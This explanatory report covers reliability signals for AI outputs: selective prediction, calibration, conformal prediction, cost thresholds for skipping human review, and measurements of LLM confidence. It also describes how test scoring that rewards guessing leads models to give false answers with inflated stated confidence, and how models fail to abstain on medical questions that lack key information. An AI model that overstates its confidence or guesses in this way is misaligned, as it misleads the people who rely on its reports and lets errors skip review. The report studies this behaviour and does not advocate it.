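# Whether reliable uncertainty estimates would change the deployment and regulation of AI in high-stakes settings

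## What is a reliability signal, and when does it justify acting without human review?

A reliability signal is an estimate, attached to a single output of an AI system, of how likely that output is to be correct. It can be a score or a simple warning. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the examples of a chatbot that displays a confidence score beside its answers and a self-driving car that sounds an alarm in a scenario it cannot handle. In medicine, aviation and other fields where a mistake can kill someone or lose a great deal of money, law or custom usually requires human oversight, meaning that a person reviews the outputs or at least has the power to stop or overrule the system. Review takes time and money, and it changes nothing for most outputs of a good system because they are already right, but nobody knows in advance which ones are. A trustworthy signal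 would give people some of that knowledge, so they could decide for each output whether review is worth the time and money.

An overall accuracy figure cannot serve as a reliability signal for individual results, as software that reads head scans for bleeding shows. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) tested a Siemens Healthineers prototype on 2,960 CT scans from the University Hospital of Würzburg in Germany. The software was right on 95.9% of them, but only about one scan in ten showed a bleed, so a program that always answered "no bleed" would have scored 89%. The 95.9% also combines two very different rates. The software was right 99.2% of the time when it reported no bleed (20 misses among 2,565 outputs), but only 74.4% of the time when it reported a bleed (101 false alarms among 395). A doctor therefore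 learns more from knowing which result the software gave than from its overall accuracy, but still cannot tell which 20 of the 2,565 "no bleed" results are wrong.

The hospital's radiologists did better, with 15 misses and 3 false alarms. Both sets of figures probably understate the errors somewhat. Results were judged against the radiologists' own written reports, and another radiologist reviewed a scan only when the software disagreed with the report, so a bleed missed by both the software and the first radiologist was counted as a clean scan.

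The prototype produces a reliability signal, a score between 50% and 100% for each scan. The score combines the scan's distance from the software's decision line with a measure of the model's internal uncertainty. Tombach and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs and chose 60%. Treating every scan below that score as suspicious would send 73 more scans, 2.5% of the total, to a radiologist. A standard measure of how well the software separates bleeds from clean scans also rose from 0.797 to 0.865. They seem to have picked the cut-off and measured the gain on the same hospital's scans, so another hospital should expect a smaller gain. They say other sites would have to set their own cut-off.

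### Answering only when confident

Selective prediction is a long-established design in which a system answers only when its reliability signal passes a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, meaning that it withholds an answer, usually so that a person can decide instead. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers.

The theory began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out the rule of rejecting a case when the probability of the best answer falls below a fixed level. It also showed how the error and rejection rates depend on each other. No other rule rejects fewer cases at the same error rate, provided that the probabilities are exactly right, and most of the difficulty since has come from meeting that condition.

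*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gave selective classification its present name and working definitions. A selective classifier combines a classifier, which produces answers, with a selection function, which accepts or rejects each case. Its coverage is the average of the selection function over all cases, and its risk is the average loss on the accepted cases only. Lowering the risk generally requires lowering the coverage.

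They also showed that a system can be certain never to err on the cases it accepts if a finite list of candidate rules contains the true one and the data have no noise. The system answers only where every candidate that fits the training data gives the same answer, and its coverage approaches 100% as the data grow. With infinitely many candidates, this can fail. Even for simple linear classifiers, there are distributions of cases on which a system can be certain of making no errors only by answering nothing. Real systems seldom face the worst distribution, but a specification that requires zero errors may leave a system unable to answer any cases.

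*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a system to abstain, which it calls ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when more than one answer fits, such as a faint smudge on a scan that could be blood or calcium. A case is novel when it is unlike anything in the training data, such as an infant's scan given to software trained only on adults. An ordinary classifier's confidence score reflects ambiguity but generally not novelty, so the score can be very high for a kind of case that was absent from the training data. Detecting novel cases requires a separate detector or a different type of model.

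### Calibration and the power to sort

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of the outputs given 90% confidence, 90% are correct. In symbols, if s is the stated confidence, a perfectly calibrated system satisfies

Pr(output correct | s = t) = t, for every level t.

Bellotti and Zhao (2025) illustrate calibration with weather forecasts in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*. When a service puts the chance of rain between 70% and 80% on 50 days of the year, its forecasts look sound if it rains on 38 of those days, but not if it rains on 20. Calibration is therefore a property of groups of outputs, since a single output is either right or wrong and neither result can show that a stated 90% was mistaken.

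A signal can pass this test perfectly and still be useless for deciding which cases need human review. We can illustrate this by comparing three invented signals on the same outputs from a system that gets 7,200 of 7,500 cases (96%) right.

| Signal | Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 96% | 7,500 | 7,200 | 96% |
| Sorting | 99% | 6,000 | 5,940 | 99% |
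| | 84% | 1,500 | 1,260 | 84% |
| Inflated | 99.9% | 6,000 | 5,940 | 99% |
| | 99% | 1,500 | 1,260 | 84% |

The constant signal gives every case the average accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated but offers no reason to review one case before another. The sorting signal is also calibrated, but 240 of the 300 errors fall in the fifth of cases it rates least reliable. The inflated signal separates the cases equally well but gives the wrong accuracy for them. Either of these last two signals would serve someone who can review only 1,500 cases equally well, since only the order matters. But the inflated signal would badly mislead someone who must decide whether 99% is safe enough to act on.

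Repairing the labels is the easier job. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that a correction that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which cases are accepted at any given coverage, so it doesn't change their accuracy either. Such a correction would turn the inflated signal into the sorting one, but it can't improve the constant signal. A correction can even do harm if it groups many scores into a few bins, because the system then has to choose at random among tied cases.

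They measure sorting power against an ideal that accepts every correct output before any wrong one. With that ordering, a system with 96% accuracy could answer 96% of cases without error. Real systems fall short of this ideal because some cases are inherently ambiguous, the model may be too weak, the scores may rank cases badly, and the test data are finite. In their image-recognition experiments, the most common correction, temperature scaling (dividing the model's raw scores by a constant), improved calibration but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most, because averaging reorders the cases.

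A model can be well calibrated on average and still be poor at identifying which of its predictions are likely to be wrong. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, trained models to recognise 25 conditions from intensive-care patients' records and chest X-rays. One leading model had an average calibration error of only about two percentage points. Yet when it withheld its uncertain cases, its average score for distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it fell from 0.739 to 0.705, where a useful signal would have raised it. The model was often uncertain about correct predictions and confident in wrong ones, especially for rarer conditions, but the common conditions masked this in the average calibration error. Giving rare conditions more weight in training more than doubled that error but raised the score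 with uncertain cases withheld to 0.764. The scores vary considerably between conditions, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but in this experiment the signal with the worse average calibration was better for choosing which cases to hand over.

A reliability signal can also come from outside the system. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five networks to look for bleeding on head scans. They counted how many agreed with a commercial detector, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, whose inner workings they could not see. Across 2,919 scans, the detector was right about 80% of the time. It was right on 91% of the scans where all five networks agreed with it and 65% of those where at least one disagreed. Agreement clearly separated more reliable results from less reliable ones, but these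 rates do not carry over to the clinic, because 45% of the test scans showed bleeding, compared with roughly 17% in a normal week at the hospital.

The signal missed 138 of the detector's 592 errors because all six models agreed on the wrong answer. Most of these cases involved very faint bleeds or features that look like blood. The signal's value also depended on how accurate the detector already was. When Fang and colleagues resampled the scans so that only 5% showed a bleed, the detector's "no bleed" outputs were right 98% of the time, and the signal improved accuracy by a relative 0.41% while raising needless alarms on 1.4% of cases. How well such signals work across current systems is a separate question.

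### A guarantee about sets of answers

Another method, conformal prediction, outputs a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen average rate, if new cases resemble the calibration data. The size of the set signals how much doubt there is, with a single answer signaling confidence. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. An ordinary classifier outputs "B". A conformal predictor with a 95% target outputs "B or D", and the doctor orders the test that tells those two apart.

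Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, start with any trained model and set aside, say, 500 cases with known answers that were not used to train it. For each case they compute a score that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. For a 90% target, they take the 451st smallest score as the cut-off, because 501 × 0.9 is 450.9, which rounds up to 451. For a new case, the prediction set includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

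The reason it works is almost as short. If the new case is of a piece with the 500, its own score is equally likely to land in any of the 501 places in the order. The chance that it lands at or below the cut-off is therefore at least 451/501, just over 90%. In general, for a chosen error level α,

Pr(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

The conformal literature calls this marginal coverage, a different quantity from the coverage of a selective system. The proof works for any model, provided the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probabilities. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this condition. Cases from a new scanner, hospital or season may not be exchangeable with the calibration cases. A difference between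 the cases a system was tested on and those it handles in use is called distribution shift, and it undermines ordinary confidence scores as well. Rabanser and Papernot found that as shift grew, abstention stopped isolating the easy cases and the classifiers became confidently wrong.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers less than it seems to. It holds even for a terrible model, as Angelopoulos and Bates stress, but the sets are then useless. If the scores are random noise, each set is a random selection of answers, large enough to include the true one 90% of the time. The guarantee is therefore the counterpart of calibration, while the size of the sets reflects how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

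The guarantee also holds only on average across cases. Suppose nine patients in ten have common conditions and their sets contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time, while for the remaining tenth the rate is 45%. The overall rate is exactly 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets miss the true diagnosis for 55% of the patients with rare conditions. Calibrating separately for each known group can fix this where there are enough cases. When inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee the rate for every individual input without further assumptions or sets too large to be useful. Bellotti and Zhao say their patient has disease B or D with 95% probability, but the theorem guarantees only that the procedure is right for 95% of patients, and this patient may belong to a group for which it does worse.

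The 90% guarantee applies to all cases together, so it doesn't ensure 90% accuracy on the cases a system handles without review. Suppose the system follows the natural policy of acting alone when the set has one member and calling a person otherwise. If 600 of 1,000 cases have one-member sets, all 100 permitted errors could fall among those 600, an error rate of 17% in the cases nobody reviews. Ruling this out requires a guarantee about the cases the system handles alone. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a method in which the user sets a target error rate and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, and labelled data is used to choose which cases the system handles alone so that their error rate stays within the target. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) is part of newer work that combines selection with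 conformal guarantees.

### The threshold rule

None of this says how confident is confident enough. The answer depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let p be the probability that an output is correct, L the cost of an error, c the cost of having a person review the case, and e the reviewer's own error rate. Acting on the output directly costs (1 − p)L on average. Review costs c whatever happens, plus eL for the errors the reviewer makes. Automation is the cheaper course when

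(1 − p)L < c + eL,

or, dividing by L, when

1 − p < e + c/L.

Acting without human review is justified when the machine's error rate exceeds the reviewer's by no more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

If L is 2,000 and c is 10, in any currency, and e is 0.01, then c/L is 0.005. The machine's error probability must therefore be below 0.015, which puts the threshold at p = 0.985. At that threshold, a case costs 30 on average with or without human review.

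Older formulations usually leave out e. Hendrickx and colleagues assign costs to correct answers, rejections and errors, but include no separate term for mistakes by whoever receives the rejected case. Fang and colleagues assumed that radiologists always label a flagged scan correctly when they estimated the benefit of their signal. Setting e to zero raises the threshold in the example to 0.995, which is stricter than is justified when the actual reviewer can make mistakes.

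As the cost of an error, L, rises, the threshold for acting without review also rises, but it never exceeds 0.99, the reviewer's own accuracy. The threshold is 0.89 when an error costs 100 and just under 0.99 when an error costs two million. When errors are very costly, the cost of review barely affects the threshold, so the decision depends almost entirely on whether the machine is as reliable as the reviewer. A regulator who requires the machine to be more reliable than the reviewer needs a justification other than expected cost.

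The constant signal in the table never reaches the threshold of 0.985, so every case still goes to review. The sorting signal releases 6,000 cases at a true reliability of 0.99. Each released case costs 20 in expected errors, whereas review would have cost 30, so the total saving is 60,000. The expected number of errors in these cases is 60 with or without review, so the saving comes entirely from reviewers' fees.

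Suppose instead that the signal assigns 0.99 to those 6,000 cases, but their true accuracy is 0.96. (This would happen if the signal picked cases at random, since 0.96 is the system's average accuracy.) There are then 240 errors instead of 60. Each case costs an average of 80, compared with 30 for review, so the total loss is 300,000. With the inflated signal, the loss rises to 375,000 because both of its labels clear the threshold and all 7,500 cases are released.

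An accurate signal saves 60,000 and an overstated one loses five times as much, so an organisation that sees more than a one-in-six chance of the overstated case should keep its reviewers. The saving also disappears if the true reliability behind the label "0.99" is 0.985, just half a percentage point lower.

Some organisations cannot or will not assign a cost to an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two alternatives to the cost-based model. In the bounded-improvement model, the user sets a maximum error rate and the system answers as many cases as it can without exceeding it. In the bounded-coverage model, the user sets the share of cases the system must answer, perhaps because there are few reviewers, and the system keeps errors as low as it can. Both models still need a signal that ranks cases by their risk of error, and choosing either limit implicitly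 assigns a cost to an error.

### What the rule leaves out

The single L treats all errors alike, but a missed bleed on a head scan can kill, whereas a false alarm takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time and causes the patient some worry. Suppose L is 20,000 for a miss and 200 for a false alarm, keep c at 10 and e at 0.01, and assume for simplicity that the reviewer's errors are of the same kind as the machine's. The threshold for acting on "no bleed" is then 0.9895, and for acting on "bleed" it is 0.94. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* also proposes separate thresholds for separate classes, but for a different reason. It shows that Chow's single cut-off stops being optimal once the estimated probabilities contain errors. In the theory of sorting power, the ideal that Rabanser and Papernot measure against counts every error equally, and they leave unequal losses to future work.

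With these invented values, the Würzburg software's average for "no bleed", 99.2%, would just meet the threshold, and its average for "bleed", 74.4%, would fall far below it. But the radiologists there erred on 0.6% of scans, not the 1% assumed. Using 0.6% for e raises the "no bleed" threshold to about 99.3%, which the software doesn't meet. A change of less than half a percentage point in the estimate of human error therefore reverses the decision, and few organisations know their reviewers' error rate that precisely.

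The reviewer's error rate, e, also varies from case to case, and the cases with a high p are likely to be easy for people as well as for software. If reviewers err on only 0.2% of the 6,000 confident cases, review costs 14 per case, automation at 0.99 costs 20, and the apparent saving of 60,000 becomes a loss of 36,000. On the residual cases, the ones left for people after the system has handled those it is confident about, e may be far above its average, and a machine that is right 90% of the time could be the better choice. The rule still holds, but only if e is the reviewer's error rate on the case at hand. It also assumes that the reviewer's judgement is independent of the machine's. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, would make e depend on that output.

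Adding up expected harm also ignores whether errors are spread out or clustered. The formula treats sixty errors made over a year by sixty tired reviewers the same as sixty errors caused in one week by a single software flaw. The second pattern may overwhelm a hospital, though it may also be easier to notice and fix.

Finally, the rule adds together costs that fall on different people. The hospital or airline saves c, while the patient or passenger bears much of L. If an organisation expects to pay only a tenth of the damage and applies the formula to its own costs, it will set L at 200 and automate anything above 0.94. Automating a case at that threshold costs everyone together 120, four times the cost of review.

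## How reliable are the confidence signals that AI systems give now?

Under the threshold rule in the earlier example, an output could skip review only if it was at least 98.5% likely to be correct. The signal therefore has to be accurate at the very top of its range, where errors are rare and hard to count. Current signals are usually better than chance at ranking outputs by how likely they are to be correct, but the numbers they give are often too high. How far off the numbers can be depends on how they are produced.

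### Output probabilities

The simplest signal is the probability that the system computes for its output. A scan classifier computes one for "bleed" and one for "no bleed". A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the signal is the probability of the token "A", "B", "C" or "D".

Language models are first trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, tends to make their probabilities accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. If the model gave too much probability to everything it considered likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower the penalty, so training tends to correct the error.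 The paper reprints OpenAI's measurements of its 2023 model GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct, but the match was much weaker after reinforcement learning. That later stage rewards answers that people or automatic graders prefer, and nothing in it keeps the probabilities accurate. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human feedback rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct.

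Output probabilities are also a poor measure of confidence in free-text answers. "Pneumonia" and "The patient has pneumonia" make the same claim but split the probability between them, so a low probability may only mean that the answer can be phrased in many ways. Outsiders can't always see the probabilities, either. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) left OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of its medical tests because the company does not release those models' token probabilities.

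### Asking the model

Anyone can ask a language model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, even when the model's internals are hidden. The rating is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right.

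Some current models fit that description well. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares stated confidence with results for models from six companies. In the "clean" version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Its stated confidence on these averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Because 98.5% is also the threshold in the earlier example, an organisation that believed the stated figure would act without review on answers that are wrong 17% of the time. At 2,000 per error, each answer would cost 342 on average, against 30 with review.

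Ranking the answers by confidence helped little. In a second version of the test, with the evidence buried, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence below 90 for only five of its scored answers. Four of those five were wrong, so low confidence was somewhat informative, but the other 22 errors all had a stated confidence of 90 or above. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did much better on the same test. It used more of the confidence scale, and was close to calibrated in the clean version and mildly overconfident in the buried one. The position paper's argument therefore seems too strong as a claim about what language models can do, but it is a fair warning against trusting any one model without testing it.

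*ConfidenceBench* (2026) ranks models by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that always gave 50% confidence would score 0.25. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than that baseline. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation in every family. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point, with scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Newer models were not always better. On questions that nobody could know the answer to, strong models were underconfident. They defaulted to 25% confidence, though their guesses were right far more often.

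However, a model can get a good Brier score even if its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 88% of the time and always says "88%" would score about 0.106, close to the best result above.

Harder tasks test whether a model can predict its own failures. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate a probability for each. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The result is modest, but the test was hard because the model had already left out the problems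 it thought it was unlikely to solve, which are the easiest to distinguish from promising ones.

### Agreement and ensembles

Another approach is to ask the same question more than once and check whether the answers agree. A model that invents a date will often invent a different one next time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a very simple version on 4,326 factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. Each model answered twice, then gave its first answer if it judged the two consistent and abstained otherwise. Their published scores imply the following rates, to within about a percentage point because of rounding.

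| Model | Coverage, one answer | Correct when answering | Coverage, with check | Correct when answering, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 72% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 51% | 51% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 55% | 54% | 63% |

Generating a second answer and comparing it with the first removed between a third and two thirds of the errors. But Claude Opus 4.5 was still wrong on 37% of the questions where its two answers agreed. A model that has learned something false will repeat it, so agreement shows that an answer is stable but not that it is correct.

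Groups of models have the same weakness. Older methods look at a single round of answers, in which a sound consensus can look identical to a mistaken one. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studies medical language models that discuss a question over several rounds, and uses the way their consensus forms as a signal of its reliability.

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task, usually from different random starting points or different samples of the data. Where the models disagree, the answer depends on accidents of training, which suggests that the data did not determine it. Ensembles performed best in Rabanser and Papernot's image experiments. But models trained on similar data tend to miss the same things, as the networks in Fang and colleagues' head-scan study did. Five small networks for reading scans are also affordable, but hardly anyone will pay to train a frontier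 language model five times to get an uncertainty estimate.

### Reading the model's internal state

A language model turns each question into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it writes anything. A probe is a small program that extracts information from these activations. To build one that estimates whether an answer is right, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations and label each answer right or wrong. They then look for a direction in the space of activations along which right answers separate from wrong ones. For a new question, the confidence signal is the position of its activations along that direction.

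*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode well-calibrated information about their own accuracy along one direction in their activations, and the confidence they state along another. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.04. This would explain how a model can give 98% confidence for nearly every answer while its activations track which answers are shaky. The paper also tests a correction in which a probe reads the internal estimate and a second step adjusts the activations so that the stated confidence matches it. This reduced calibration error in every model tested, compared with both the unmodified model and an earlier method that treats the model as a black box.

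Probing seems the most promising method for language models, but it has practical limits. It requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a closed model does not have. A probe can also learn a shortcut. If most of the wrong answers in its training set concern rare drugs, it may learn to detect rare drugs instead of errors, and then miss a confident error about a common drug.

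### Training for accurate confidence

Developers can also reward good confidence directly. Suppose a model states a confidence s in an answer that has a probability p of being right, and receives a reward of −(s − 1)² if it is right and −s² if it is wrong. Its expected reward is

−p(1 − s)² − (1 − p)s²,

which is highest when s = p. Exaggeration and false modesty both lower it. The reward also improves when the model separates its good answers from its bad ones, so it discourages the constant signal too.

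A simpler scheme gives the model a fixed reward for answering "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds such a reward to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting overall performance, and they worked best with larger models. The size of the reward determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, the model does best by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Training this way fixes one trade-off between errors and abstentions, but a hospital and a travel agency would want different ones.

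All of these rewards teach the model about the questions in its training set, so whether the habit carries over to other subjects needs to be measured each time. *Unanimously Wrong* cites a 2025 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that ordinary training for reasoning can, by contrast, make models worse at abstaining.

### Why models guess

Accurate confidence may be trainable, but many models lack it. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute much of this to how the field scores models.

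Their argument about pretraining starts from facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can know only if its training text repeats them often enough. They prove that, in a simplified setting, a calibrated pretrained model must produce falsehoods at a rate roughly equal to the share of such facts that appear only once in the data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. "Calibrated" here refers to the probabilities the model assigns to texts, so a model can be calibrated in this sense and still fabricate dates.

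Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, which is better than abstaining however small p is. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and finished models, which favors models that guess over models that abstain. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

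Their proposed cure is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, answering beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, that is, when p > L/(1 + L).

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. The 98.5% threshold from the earlier example would need a penalty of about 66, so even the strictest of these tests is lenient for high-stakes work.

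When Kalai and colleagues told the four models in the table above about the penalty, all of them abstained more as it rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, every model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by abstaining on all 4,326 questions. Once the rules were stated, the check also improved scores at every penalty, whereas under plain accuracy it lowered every model's score. These results support the claim about incentives, but they don't show that grading made the models overconfident, since nobody trained two versions of a model under different grading schemes and compared them. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely name a threshold, so a model has to infer how much an error would matter.

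### Scores when errors cost points

One widely followed test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), does penalize wrong answers. It asks factual questions in fields that include law, health and software engineering, and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Abstentions count as zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0 on the first version in November 2025. By late 2026, the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 54 on the newer version, which is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

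A model can reach a high score by getting more questions right or by getting fewer wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and gives no full answer to the rest. When the models do give a full answer, Gemini 4 Carbon is right about 93% of the time and Fable 5.1 about 76%.

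A user's choice between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 should depend on how harmful an error would be. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. With a 9-point penalty, they would score about 17 and −130. Both might abstain more if told the penalty. Progress over the past year has clearly been enormous, though 93% on difficult questions is still well short of 98.5%. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Claude Fable 5's earlier record, in June 2026, also came from greater accuracy rather than fewer false answers. Buyers therefore have to check separately how often a model answers correctly and how reliably it abstains when it would be wrong.

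### Evidence from medicine

In the intensive-care study described in the previous section, Lechuga López and colleagues measured uncertainty by the spread of the model's output probabilities, so a prediction near 50% counted as uncertain. They then withheld progressively more cases, starting with the most uncertain. Abstention lowered the performance of the leading model and, on average, of all five standard models they compared. Two of these used only hospital records or only X-rays, and three combined the two. Temperature scaling did not change these results.

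The researchers attribute the problem to miscalibration on the rarer conditions. Among patients who had a given condition, the best-known model's calibration error averaged 49 percentage points, against 9 among patients who did not. But this comparison overstates the fault, because any calibrated model will look bad on it when a condition is rare. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 10% chance of a disease, about ten of them should have it. Among those ten, the stated chance is 10% and the true rate is 100%, a gap of 90 points, even though the model has made no mistake.

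A more basic problem may be which cases the system withholds. When a disease is rare, the patients whose predicted risk is near 50% are the ones most likely to have it. Setting them aside leaves a large group of confident "no" results that includes a few sick patients who are very hard to find. The group's overall error rate could still be low. Distance from 50% is therefore a poor test of which cases need a doctor when a condition is rare and dangerous, and a separate, stricter threshold for "no" makes more sense. The study used a single data source.

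Another problem is that language models often answer medical questions when they should ask for more information. Machcha and colleagues took 1,007 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. They made four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without its most informative clue, and one with both changes. They tested about twenty models, of which GPT-4.1 was the most advanced. Showing the models worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly affected how often they abstained, and bigger models were not consistently better. Alibaba's Qwen models abstained slightly less when their reasoning mode was on.

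To see whether the models abstained when they should, human raters reviewed 49 questions with the key clue removed and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of them. The Qwen models abstained on only 5 of those 38, and on 2 of the other 11.

These are small numbers from models that newer ones have overtaken, and the basic prompt encouraged guessing. It told the model that one option was correct and asked it to do its best to select it, which puts the model in the exam mode that Kalai and colleagues describe. A clinic could write a better prompt, but the result is still a warning against relying on a model's own decision to abstain without testing it on incomplete cases, which are common in real consultations.

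### Controlling errors among the cases acted on

Instead of taking a system's confidence scores at face value, its builders can use cases with known answers to work out how high a score has to be before they rely on it. As the previous section explained, an ordinary conformal guarantee covers all cases together, so the errors may be concentrated among the cases that nobody reviews. In 2026 Ying Jin, Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik at Harvard described StratCP, a method that addresses this problem, in Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*.

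StratCP works on top of an existing model and separates patients for whom doctors can act on the model's call from the rest. For a proposed call, such as "this tumour has an IDH mutation" (a genetic change that helps to classify brain tumours), it compares the patient's score with those of calibration patients. This gives a p-value, which is small if patients for whom the call would be wrong rarely score that high. A standard statistical procedure then selects as many patients as it can while keeping the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong calls among the selected patients, below a limit such as 5%.

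StratCP defers the remaining patients to a second group and gives each a set of possible diagnoses. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, so with a cut-off based on all patients, the sets would miss the true diagnosis too often. StratCP instead runs its selection step on the calibration patients, keeps those it would have deferred, and sets the cut-off from them alone. The set then contains the true diagnosis for a chosen share of deferred patients, such as 95%.

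The tests used images of the retina and microscope slides of brain tumours. In predicting IDH mutations, 4.6% of StratCP's calls were wrong. Standard conformal prediction, with the same 5% target, was wrong for 9.6% of the patients it selected, so errors did accumulate beyond the target. In a task with 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, but StratCP selected 119 patients on average and the standard method 98. In a third task, identifying brain-tumour patients likely to survive at least 18 months, StratCP was right for 95.4% of those it selected, compared with 77.7% when acting on the model's top prediction.

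This is about the best that current methods offer for this decision, because the guarantee applies to the cases the machine handles alone. A 5% limit is still more than three times the error rate that the earlier example allowed. A stricter limit is possible, but the method would then select fewer patients. Like every guarantee of this type, it holds only on average.

### Why no method can promise 90% for every patient

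Without assumptions about the population, no method can give patients a useful guarantee that it is right 90% of the time for people exactly like them. Vladimir Vovk proved this, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved another form of it. The result applies when inputs are so detailed that no exact combination comes up twice, as with scans or full medical records. Suppose a method promises that, for every possible input and whatever the population is like, its set of answers has at least a 90% chance of containing the true one. Then, for practically every input, it must include each possible answer at least 90% of the time, however absurd that answer is. When the answer is a number, such as months of survival, the expected width of the range is infinite.

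The reason is that the calibration data contain nobody exactly like this patient. If patients with exactly these features had some unexpected disease, and everyone else were as the data suggest, the calibration data would look the same. A method whose guarantee holds in that case too must therefore always allow for the unexpected disease, and the same reasoning applies to every other disease on the list.

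Weakening the guarantee slightly doesn't help much. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues considered a 90% guarantee for every group that makes up at least 5% of patients, without naming the groups in advance. One way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% overall. Errors then affect 0.5% of all patients, and even if they all fell in a single 5% group, that group's error rate would be 10%. The researchers proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude one, so the prediction sets have to be about as large as for a 99.5% guarantee.

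The escape routes all involve giving something up:

- Name the groups beforehand, for example by age band, sex and scanner type, and calibrate for each. The promise then says nothing about groups that nobody thought of. Newer methods allow the groups to overlap.
- Assume smoothness, meaning that similar patients have similar risks. Near neighbours then count as evidence about this patient. The assumption is often reasonable, but it is weakest for unusual patients, who have few neighbours.
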